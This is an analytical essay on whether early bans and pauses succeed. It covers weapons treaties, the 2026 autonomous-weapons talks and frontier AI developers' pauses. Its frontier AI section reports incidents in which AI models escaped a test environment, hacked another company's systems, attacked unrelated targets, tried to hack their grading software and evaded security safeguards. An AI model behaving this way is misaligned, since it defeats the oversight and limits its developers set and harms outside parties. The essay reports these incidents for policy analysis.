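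Some of the twelve make sense only for weapons. Others apply to almost any attempt to act early:

| A weapons ban is more likely to succeed if... | Does this apply to other measures? |
|---|---|
| The weapon is ineffective | Yes, if it means that people lose little by giving something up |
| Armies have another way to achieve the same aim | Yes: biologists could switch to weakened bacteria |
| People understand the weapon and can compare it with familiar ones | It helps, but the biologists managed without it |
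| Governments have already regulated it or something similar | Yes: the NIH built on existing precautions for handling microbes |
| It is unlikely to disrupt society or warfare | Partly: the new DNA methods transformed biology, but most of the delays were short |
| Armed forces have not yet adopted it | Not to repairs: two-digit years were already everywhere |
| It causes excessive injury by current medical standards | No |
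| It is inherently indiscriminate | No |
| It is notorious enough to alarm the public and inspire campaigns | Yes |
| Governments are sufficiently committed | Yes, for whoever has to act |
| The ban is clear and narrow | Yes |
| Others can identify violations | Partly: the moratorium had no inspections |

The list is a useful set of questions, but it can't predict much by itself. Crootof warns that each successful ban may be the product of "hard work and happy coincidence", and she doesn't say how much weight each trait deserves. She also calls government commitment the best indicator of success, which is nearly circular because a ban can't exist unless governments want one.

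The two studies don't fully agree either. According to the combined list, bans on familiar weapons are more likely to succeed, but Watts found a mixed record. Governments were surprisingly willing to restrict early aerial bombing, chemical weapons and biological weapons, but they resisted early limits on submarines, nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. Watts also sees the established principles of the law of war, including the rule against unnecessary suffering, as the main guide to whether a ban will succeed. Crootof gives arguments about suffering less weight because campaigners have made them about nearly every weapon they wanted to ban.

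Watts is cautious about the advantage of acting before armies adopt a weapon. Governments are unlikely to adopt one that plainly breaks the law of war, so the weapons still unused when they consider a ban may be ones armies had already rejected. Blinding lasers fit this explanation, since the Pentagon had cancelled several laser weapons before anyone negotiated a treaty.

Both scholars emphasise military effectiveness. Crootof quotes a 1928 study, which concluded that "a weapon will be restricted in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". She accepts this only in part. Chemical weapons proved useful in many situations, yet the ban on them is now one of the more effective bans. Most of the failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and, at the time, the only way to accomplish a particular task.

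Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, start from these two studies and separate governments' reasons for wanting a limit from the practical factors that allow it to work. These factors include a clear rule, a way to check compliance, a small number of essential countries, and armies' ability to obey the rule.

The limits on submarine warfare show why this matters. In treaties of 1930 and 1936, nearly all the major naval powers agreed that submarines must not attack merchant ships without first ensuring the safety of everyone on board. But submarines had no room for extra passengers, and they couldn't escort a captured ship to port because they relied on stealth. In the Second World War, nearly all the countries with submarines broke the rule.

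The laser protocol was much easier to obey than the rules on submarine warfare because armies could keep their laser rangefinders. Biologists could also comply with their rules by waiting for the weakened bacteria they required. A submarine captain in wartime was unlikely to wait for a submarine large enough to let him comply.

### Lasers and landmines in Vienna

The 1995 conference that banned blinding lasers had another main task, strengthening the existing rules on landmines. *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, Goldblat's chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, records that the conference completed only the laser protocol.

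Landmines met several of the conditions better than blinding lasers did. Mines had already caused great suffering in countries such as Afghanistan, Angola and Cambodia, so nobody had to imagine the harm. The Convention already included a protocol on mines, which delegates could build on. Representatives of nearly 70 campaign groups and other private organisations followed the conference, and the Red Cross, which had done much of the work on lasers, was running an international media campaign against antipersonnel mines.

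The talks on mines needed two more sessions, and in May 1996 they produced a weak compromise. The revised protocol banned antipersonnel mines that ordinary equipment could not detect, but allowed a grace period that might last more than ten years. It also encouraged armies to use mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. Goldblat judged that these design changes could not significantly reduce casualties.

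The same conference considered blinding lasers and mines in the same year, under the same consensus rule, so the forum alone can't explain why it banned lasers but not mines. Public concern can't explain it either, since the campaign against mines was better organised than the one against lasers. The most likely explanation is that armies already owned mines in large numbers and wanted to keep using them.

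But some of the difference in results may reflect the size of the task. The laser negotiators had to write a short, new text and left out whatever they could not settle, including verification. The mine negotiators had to revise a complicated set of rules for a weapon in use around the world.

Supporters of a complete mine ban then took the issue out of the Convention. Rosert and Sauer explain that they negotiated in a separate process, which allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. This led to the Mine Ban Convention of 1997, the first agreement to ban a weapon already widely used around the world. By 2015 it had 161 parties, though not China, Russia or the United States. Crootof reports that the production and use of antipersonnel mines had still fallen dramatically.

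The mine ban came too late to count as preemptive governance, but it shows that campaigners can partly choose how many people must agree. They can write a treaty without the countries that object, though those countries remain free to use the weapon. This worked reasonably well for mines because each army that gives them up means fewer mines in the ground, whatever other armies do. It would work badly against a danger that a single holdout could impose on everyone.

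The failure to ban mines in 1995 also shows that terrible harm isn't enough to produce a ban. Mines usually injure a few people at a time, often long after a war has ended, which may be why they had never produced a focusing event as sudden as the loss of the *Titanic*.

### Two declarations from 1899

Governments also acted early at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where they adopted one declaration against dropping explosives from balloons and another against projectiles that spread poisonous gas. Within twenty years armies had bombed cities from the air and used gas on a large scale. The two declarations failed in different ways.

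The balloon declaration banned bombing from balloons and by "other new methods of a similar nature", but only for five years. According to Crootof, twenty-four states ratified it. They gave up very little, because drifting balloons were poor at hitting targets. The Wright brothers flew their aeroplane in 1903, before the ban expired.

France, Italy, Japan, Russia and Spain did not ratify the 1907 renewal of the ban, and Germany agreed to it only if all the other participants did. Crootof cites a 1910 explanation that governments wanted to explore the military uses of aircraft. She suggests that more governments might have accepted a ban limited to balloons, without the phrase about other new methods. In November 1911, an Italian airman dropped bombs from an aeroplane in Libya. The 1899 ban had expired by then, and Italy had not accepted the new one.

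The ban was possible in 1899 because states gave up little by accepting it. The original declaration was temporary, and several major powers declined to renew it once flying became useful.

The gas declaration had no such time limit. Watts notes that the major powers had not yet widely deployed chemical weapons when they adopted it. Captain Alfred Mahan, an American delegate, was unimpressed by the moral argument, saying that people had always called new weapons barbarous but eventually adopted them.

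The declaration covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread harmful gas. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which were not projectiles. An army could also argue that a gas shell that scattered metal fragments had more than one purpose. The French reading of "specifically designed" in 1995 would have left a similar gap in the laser protocol, and the Red Cross was right to have it closed. Narrow rules are easier to accept but can also be easier to avoid. Scharre and Lamberth argue that simple rules such as "no gas" work better because everyone knows what to expect.

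They also think that fear of retaliation in kind, rather than international disapproval, restrains an army in the middle of a war. That may be another reason a peacetime declaration had so little effect in 1915.

The 1899 declaration on gas may still have had some value. Governments agreed on a qualified ban soon after the First World War and a comprehensive one later. Crootof thinks earlier rules can make a stronger treaty easier to reach, and notes that scholars have traced the success of the chemical weapons ban to much older prohibitions on poison. Watts offers a simpler explanation, that the war had shown gas would not bring victory. Both may be true, and it is hard to tell how much the declaration contributed.

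### Which conditions look necessary?

The most necessary condition seems to be that the people who could block or break a measure expect to be better off accepting it, or at least not much worse off, for as long as the measure has to last. All three successes met this condition. The mine talks of 1995 did not, because armies valued their mines, and the balloon ban stopped meeting it once aeroplanes arrived. The mine ban of 1997 fits this condition less well. Its supporters no longer needed the main objectors, but some of the countries that joined must have given up a weapon they found useful. Public disapproval probably made keeping mines less attractive to them.

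This explanation risks being circular, since one can always say afterwards that people agreed because the cost was acceptable to them. It is useful only if the evidence of the cost comes from before the decision. For lasers it does, because the Pentagon had spent little on them by its own standards and had repeatedly cancelled them. For the Year 2000 problem, firms could calculate what a failed billing system would cost. The evidence is thinner for the biologists, who had no good estimate of either the danger or the lawsuits.

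For bans and pauses, a clear line between what must stop and what may continue also looks close to necessary. Biologists could look up which experiments to defer, and armies knew that they could keep their laser rangefinders. The equivalent for a repair, such as the Year 2000 work, is knowing how to recognise the fault.

A trusted technical body seems very helpful, but the evidence that it is necessary is weaker. Rosert and Sauer describe the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch as gatekeepers whose support helps determine which weapons governments discuss. After these organisations took up small arms, work on international rules followed, but there was no such process for depleted uranium, which they neglected. However, they may prefer causes they expect to win, and that alone would produce the same pattern.

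Technical work isn't enough to bring about early action. In 1911 the Board of Trade had a lifeboat scale from its own surveyor, a narrow problem, and the power to make rules for British ships. But it had no sense that a disaster was near, and the shipowners who would have had to pay for the boats had little to gain from them.

The remaining conditions seem helpful, and one can often replace another. Self-interest led most private companies to act, much as enforcement led federal agencies to. Biologists had little evidence, but they were few enough to put pressure on one another. Publicity also helped. Grace notes that people often credit *The Andromeda Strain*, a 1971 film about a deadly microbe, with feeding public fears about the research. Berg thought having journalists at Asilomar kept the meeting from looking secret.

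Three successes can't establish much more than this. Suppose each of the eight conditions in the first table occurs in half of all attempts at early action, successful or not, and independently of the others. The chance that a particular condition appears in all three cases is then ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The chance that at least one of the eight does so is 1 − (7/8)⁸, or about 66 per cent. So the three cases could easily share a condition that made no difference.

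Three cases also cannot show that a condition they share is necessary. Even if 63 per cent of all successful early actions lacked it, three chosen at random would all have it about one time in twenty. The failures help, but scholars remember them because something went badly wrong. Grace treats Asilomar as a single data point, valuable mainly because there are so few others.

A better test would start with a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as the "future weapons" that diplomats discussed in the 1970s. One could then check which weapons led to a rule, which were built without one, and which were never built.

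## Do those conditions hold for autonomous weapons?

Two conditions seemed almost necessary in the earlier cases: an acceptable cost and a clear line between what must stop and what may continue. Neither holds for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human approval once activated. These weapons are the closest test of the conditions because campaigners cite the laser ban as their model and want a new protocol to the same convention. After twelve years of talks, governments agreed in November 2026 to keep drafting a document but left open whether it will be binding.

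### The argument over the laser precedent

*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to Convention delegates from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, lists five concerns that people had raised about both blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. Three were that the weapons threatened civilians, were likely to spread, and offended the public conscience, a standard the laws of war have recognised since 1899. The fourth was that governments disagreed about whether existing law already forbade the weapons, a question that a specific treaty would settle. Finally, some governments feared that a ban would restrict useful technology. Human Rights Watch replied that armies had kept their laser rangefinders, and that a ban on autonomous weapons would not affect self-driving cars or remote-controlled drones.

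The point about spread is the strongest because it appeals to armies' self-interest. Experts at the 1991 Red Cross meeting expected rich countries to have blinding lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon than if everybody did. In July 2015 more than 3,000 researchers in AI and robotics made a similar prediction about autonomous weapons, calling them the "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". But an army will accept this reasoning only if it expects to lose more from its enemies' weapons than it gains from its own.

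Human Rights Watch conceded that autonomous weapons were a broad class, whereas blinding lasers were one type, and that autonomous weapons could transform war in a way lasers never would have. It concluded that this made a ban more urgent.

Crootof replied that Human Rights Watch had not considered how these differences would affect governments' willingness to give the weapons up. The more a weapon could transform war, the more harm it might do and the less willing armies are to give it up. Both could be right, because Human Rights Watch argued that a ban was needed and Crootof argued that one was unlikely.

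Crootof thought only one of the twelve traits on her list, an active public campaign, favoured a ban. Armies already used autonomous weapons, some of them for jobs that nothing else could do, especially where a person would react too slowly. A ship's crew that first detects a missile 6 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, has 20 seconds to stop it. Crootof also saw no agreed line between the systems armies already used and those that alarmed campaigners. The weapons mostly deliver ordinary bullets and explosives, so they need not cause unusually cruel wounds.

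Governments may regulate a weapon that they refuse to ban, as they did with nuclear weapons. She suggested a new convention with separate protocols on matters such as accountability and the spread of the weapons.

### Requiring human control instead of banning a category

Rosert and Sauer criticised the campaign from a friendlier position, since Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that helped to start it. They thought campaigners were copying methods that had worked against very different weapons:

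| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | "Killer robots", which sounds like science fiction |
| Typical injury | Blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| Main legal principle | No unnecessary suffering | Distinguish civilians from combatants | Human control, which is not yet a binding rule |
| Leading governments | Sweden and France | Canada | None by 2020 |

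Their main objection was that autonomy is a function rather than a category of weapon. An operator might choose a drone's targets in the morning and let the drone choose its own in the afternoon, after the enemy has jammed the radio link, and nobody could tell the difference by looking at the drone.

They therefore advised campaigners to ask for a duty to keep weapons under meaningful human control, instead of a ban on a type of weapon. Such a duty could apply to any weapon, so diplomats would not have to agree on which ones count as autonomous. They would still have to agree on how much control is enough. For example, a soldier who has two seconds to approve a target that a computer has chosen arguably has control, but hardly meaningful control. Rosert and Sauer admit that the concept of meaningful human control is still fuzzy.

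They also advised campaigners to rely less on the claim that machines can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, because better software might make it false. They preferred the argument that letting a machine decide who dies violates human dignity, which would still apply if the machine made no mistakes.

### Limits that other countries could check

Scharre and Lamberth argue that a ban on AI in war would be much less clear than a ban on gas, because people disagree about what counts as AI. It would also be hard to verify, because an army could install different software on a missile after it passed inspection.

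Governments could get around this by limiting something visible. If they fear swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, whether or not the drones can choose targets. Similarly, Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile because checking which ones carried nuclear warheads would have been harder.

Governments could also agree on rules for how machines behave, such as how uncrewed warships must act near other ships or how an armed machine must signal before it escalates. Other countries could watch for violations without seeing the software, although an update could change the behaviour overnight.

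The limits on autonomous weapons that are easiest to accept seem to leave out most of what campaigners fear. Armies would find it very hard to give up small armed drones, especially now that both sides in Ukraine rely on them. Rules for uncrewed ships would be much easier to accept and might prevent an accidental clash, but they would do little about machines that choose which people to kill.

### The talks from 2014 to 2026

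Human Rights Watch had hoped that governments would decide in December 2016 to negotiate a protocol and would complete it within a year or two. Governments held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal expert group first met in 2017. In 2023, governments asked the group to draft the elements of a possible agreement by 2026.

The expert group adopted its text on 4 September 2026. Earlier that day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the United States and Russia would let the text pass. The fullest account of the text is *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents.

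The text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator intervening. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. People remain responsible for an attack. Armies should keep the weapons under a responsible human command, limit the types of target and the time and area in which the weapons operate, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They should also guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much.

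This is close to the duty that Rosert and Sauer recommended, but it contains no new prohibitions. The Red Cross complained that the experts had only confirmed general principles of existing law. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and another on those whose effects nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but is not in the final text.

On 29 October the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly called on the Convention's members to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained.

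In a paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, which governments could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as the technology changed. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Its timetable ran to 2031. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama instead proposed a binding protocol, with a draft ready within a year.

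The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed through the final night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" for "instrument". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still called for governments to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

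Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats accused Russia of deliberate obstruction but said the American delegates had looked for a compromise, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* (2026), a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* report. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Israel also opposed the binding rules that about 100 countries wanted.

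Under the final decision, the expert group must write the instrument by consensus and report in 2028. It must also agree by consensus on whether to recommend making the instrument a binding protocol, so any country can block either the instrument or the recommendation. The group will meet for ten days a year, 20 in all. The seven countries had asked for 25 days in 2027 alone.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, while the Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity, Anews reported. The decision is a small step forward, since the group's previous task was only to list what an agreement might contain.

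The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the dispute over whether the document will be legally binding. Scharre and Lamberth found that an arms agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on its success. Countries broke treaties on gas and bombing, but an informal 1985 agreement to control exports used for chemical weapons has held. That gives some support to the American preference for a non-binding document. But even a voluntary agreement must say clearly what armies should not do, and the new mandate doesn't require that.

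### Is there still time to act first?

In 2015 Human Rights Watch wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet". In November 2026 it issued a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, in which an Amnesty International official said they were "no longer a hypothetical future threat".

Part of the change depends on definitions. For decades, some defensive systems have fired at incoming threats without human approval, and Rosert and Sauer count the Harpy, a munition that loiters until it finds a target, as fully autonomous. Crootof was therefore right that such weapons were already in service in 2015. Human Rights Watch could reply that it meant weapons without meaningful human control, but that term had no agreed definition.

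The evidence of battlefield use is limited. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports activists' claims that drones able to strike independently have been used in some conflicts, though not widely. Reuters, as relayed by Khaama Press, mentions concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A drone may have such functions without its operator using them. None of these reports identifies an attack in which investigators confirmed that no human had approved the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved.

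There is much more evidence of AI-assisted attacks, in which software helps to find targets and people decide whether to strike. Antena 3 reports that Israel and the United States have used such systems in tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, and that many people died. These strikes do not show that autonomous weapons have caused large-scale harm. If a commander chose each target and the time of the attack, the strikes would fall outside the expert group's definition.

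The distinction can be small in practice. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war. One officer approving them all in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many officers presumably shared the work and planned some of it in advance, so the real time may have been much longer. But an officer who approves a computer's suggestions in seconds adds little judgement, and a treaty limited to autonomous weapons might not cover such a system.

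Action could therefore still be preemptive, because the test is whether large-scale harm has occurred, not whether the weapons exist. Governments haven't yet taken such action. The September text and the November mandate address the right danger, but they don't bind any army and require little of governments beyond attending meetings.

### Which conditions fail

| Condition | Does it hold for autonomous weapons? |
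|---|---|
| People can demonstrate the danger | Partly: tests can reveal mistakes, but there is no distinctive injury |
| A deadline or a sign that the danger is near | Yes: reports of use, though no fixed date |
| Few people have to agree | No: 128 countries, any of which can block a decision |
| Acting costs little | No: armies expect large advantages |
| A narrow target | Not for a ban on the whole category |
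| A trusted body does the technical work | Yes: the Red Cross, with an official expert group |
| Private incentives | Hardly any |
| Somebody can enforce the measure | No |

Some of these failures would not rule out a ban, since the laser ban also lacked enforcement and private incentives, and a single country could have blocked it. But secret violations would be harder to notice with autonomous weapons, because a bullet wound looks the same whether a person or a computer chose the target.

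Signs that the danger is near are also less helpful now than they were for blinding lasers. In 1995 diplomats saw a Chinese sales leaflet for a blinding laser, a weapon that armies had not yet widely adopted. Reports that autonomous weapons are already in use may alarm the public in the same way, but they also suggest that some armies have begun to rely on these weapons.

The condition that fails most seriously is that armies lose little by giving up the weapon. They lost little by giving up blinding lasers, but autonomous weapons act faster, need fewer people, and can keep fighting without a radio link. The United States and Russia are both trying to keep their freedom to develop them.

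The Red Cross's proposal would require militaries to give up less and would define more clearly what is banned. A warship could keep an automatic defence against missiles, much as armies kept their laser rangefinders in 1995, because the ban would cover only weapons that target people or behave unpredictably. Diplomats would still have to decide whether a weapon that attacks tanks, and so kills their crews, counts as targeting people. They would also have to decide how predictable a weapon must be. Even so, the proposal looks like the best available equivalent of the laser ban.

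### One objector in 1995, several in 2026

Countries could adopt the laser ban under the consensus rule because the United States, the only declared opponent in January 1995, changed its position before the conference opened. That September its delegation said it would accept a protocol that did not restrict its other military lasers. The other countries could agree to this because they only wanted to ban blinding lasers. A similar exception now would defeat the purpose of a broad ban on autonomous weapons, because the United States wants to keep autonomy itself.

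A change in the US position would also no longer be enough. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, and Israel voted against negotiations in October.

Rosert and Sauer recommended challenging the consensus rule, which they say is a tradition and not a requirement of the Convention. The 2026 conference could not agree on its rules of procedure, so Russia seems unlikely to accept a change that would take away its veto.

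Supporters could instead write a separate treaty, as they did for landmines. Rosert and Sauer thought it was too early for this in 2020, when only 30 of the Convention's members supported a ban and no influential government was leading the effort. That objection is weaker now that about 100 countries want binding rules and seven have proposed a timetable. But the main objectors would probably stay out. Their absence would matter more than it did for landmines, because a country that gives up autonomous weapons may still face an enemy whose machines react faster than its soldiers can. Even sympathetic governments therefore have a reason to hesitate.

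## Do those conditions hold for the most capable AI systems?

People who worry about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, have at least three different disasters in mind, whereas diplomats who argue about autonomous weapons roughly agree on what those weapons would do. A measure against one AI disaster may do little about the others.

One danger is misuse, such as a criminal using an AI system to attack computer networks or a terrorist using one to design a biological weapon. As with the Year 2000 problem, likely victims of cyberattacks can repair their software beforehand. Another danger is loss of control, in which a system pursues something its developers never intended and they can't stop it. This is closer to biologists' worry in 1974 about what might escape from their own laboratories.

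The third disaster might happen slowly, with people handing decisions to machines one at a time, each time for a good reason, until they could no longer take them back. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions a report that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has rejected the idea. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, warns that people could be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, even if it followed its instructions perfectly, according to *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

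A gradual loss of human influence has no single moment that people could act to prevent. No single bank causes a disaster by letting software approve its loans. Two-digit years also spread gradually, but programmers could set a computer's clock forward to see what would happen in 2000. The precedents are therefore more useful for thinking about misuse and loss of control.

### The break-ins of 2026

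In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broken into another company's internal system (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, CNN). That company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm of agents, AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacking targets unrelated to their task and trying to hack the software that was grading them. The incident hurt no one and did little economic damage. Amodei adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Later an internal OpenAI model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

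Anything companies now do about break-ins of this size is reactive. Action against a much larger disaster can still be preemptive.

It is harder to say how much the small incidents reveal about a large one. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He assumes that AI systems will become more capable while behaving as badly as they did in July. That may be right, but developers are also trying to improve the systems' behaviour, and he offers no calculation. He knows more than most people about unreleased models, but he also runs a company that might benefit from rules its rivals would have to follow.

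Even so, this is better evidence than the biologists had in 1974, when nobody could point to an altered organism that had escaped and done something unexpected. A regulator can also no longer argue that the record is clean, as the Board of Trade's adviser did about lifeboats.

### Asking other people to stop

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks, followed the biologists' example by bringing AI researchers to the same conference centre at Asilomar. They adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. Under one principle, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Under another, AI systems able to improve themselves should be under strict control. But nobody had to postpone an experiment, and the principles didn't define strict control.

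In March 2023 the institute went further and published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading company stopped. Most of the signatories were asking others to stop, unlike in 1974, when they had included people who were ready to do the recombinant DNA experiments themselves.

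Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the time. The models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he argues, provide plenty of useful evidence. This is the Collingridge dilemma from a developer's point of view: a pause would have been much less disruptive in 2023, but researchers would have learned less from it. He doesn't mention that governments could have used the time to work out how to slow development in the future, which employees of the AI companies were asking for three years later.

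Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared within about a week of OpenAI's disclosure, with 1,171 signatories. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so this time the people doing the work had signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

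The signatories did not all want the same thing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he would rather have a plan than panic in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

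In September Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and the governments of those countries would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step.

### A promise to pause, withdrawn

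Anthropic had once promised more. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company couldn't keep up with the required safety procedures. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

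Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the announcement:

- Its researchers often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available before it finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and had come to care more about competitiveness than about safety.
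- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place. The strictest level of protection against theft by foreign intelligence services was, according to RAND, "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the more general argument that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful one will lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

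The argument about rivals is sound as far as it goes, but it was just as true in 2023. By the time the policy changed, keeping the promise would probably have meant giving up more. Anthropic had left the safeguards for later levels largely undefined because the models that would need them were several generations away. Support for the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons similarly faded once aircraft became useful. Anthropic restructured its policy before its models reached the higher levels and, according to its own list of versions, revised it three more times by the end of May.

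The promise still had some effect. Anthropic credits it with speeding up its work on filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, describes such policies as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union. The NIH turned scientists' promises into rules in much the same way in 1976.

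### Two real pauses

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced that it had voluntarily delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay. But he had already given the July break-in as one of his two reasons for slowing down in general, so the delay wasn't entirely independent of it.

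OpenAI paused first, and its pause was more clearly a reaction. In September, after the internal model had reached the internet, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November essay by OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

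If the companies' accounts are accurate, both pauses meet the tests for preemptive governance, because they were costly and aimed to prevent a harm that had not yet occurred on a large scale. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions Anthropic's account. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. Anthropic also continued to release new products, including two on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

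The critic concedes that Anthropic probably did delay something, because its October share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The outside evaluators now working with Anthropic might be able to check the dates. In any case, the biologists' moratorium had no inspectors either.

A better reason for doubt is that the measures are small. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) notes that smaller research runs continued during the delay. Anthropic also promised that if a new model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making its successors more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He hopes such waiting periods will slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

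The wait's effect can be estimated roughly. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports a finding by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that AI help makes Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If researchers lost all that help for 14 days, they would work at about half speed and fall about seven days behind. The actual delay would be shorter, because they could still use the previous model. By the same reasoning, a 90-day wait would set them back at most about 45 days.

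Anthropic has taken other steps that may matter more. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of the company's technical staff have moved to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others are due to follow, including people who led work on capabilities. Amodei calls these measures experiments, not permanent commitments.

### How different is this from 1974?

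| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could break a pause | Biologists in a small field | A few American companies, and Chinese ones not far behind |
| Money at stake | Mostly research grants | $81.3 billion from Anthropic's share sale alone |
| Rivalry | Credit for publishing first | Leads of a few months, and competition between states |
| What stopped | Two named types of experiment | Some work on each company's own latest models |
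| Who decided on restarting | A conference, then the NIH | Each company |
| Enforcement | None until the NIH attached conditions to funding | None |

The number of participants is probably not the main obstacle. Training a frontier model takes so much money and computing power that few organisations can do it, perhaps fewer than the laboratories that could join pieces of DNA in 1974.

Rivalry is a more serious problem. Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up about half its lead. Biologists who waited seven months had less reason to worry about losing a discovery to a colleague, because their colleagues were observing the moratorium too.

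No agency has the NIH's control over funding either. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who generally want new models sooner. A government would probably need legislation to enforce a pause.

Companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Before 2000, Congress eased similar legal worries so that companies could share information about date faults, but agreeing to delay products goes much further than sharing information.

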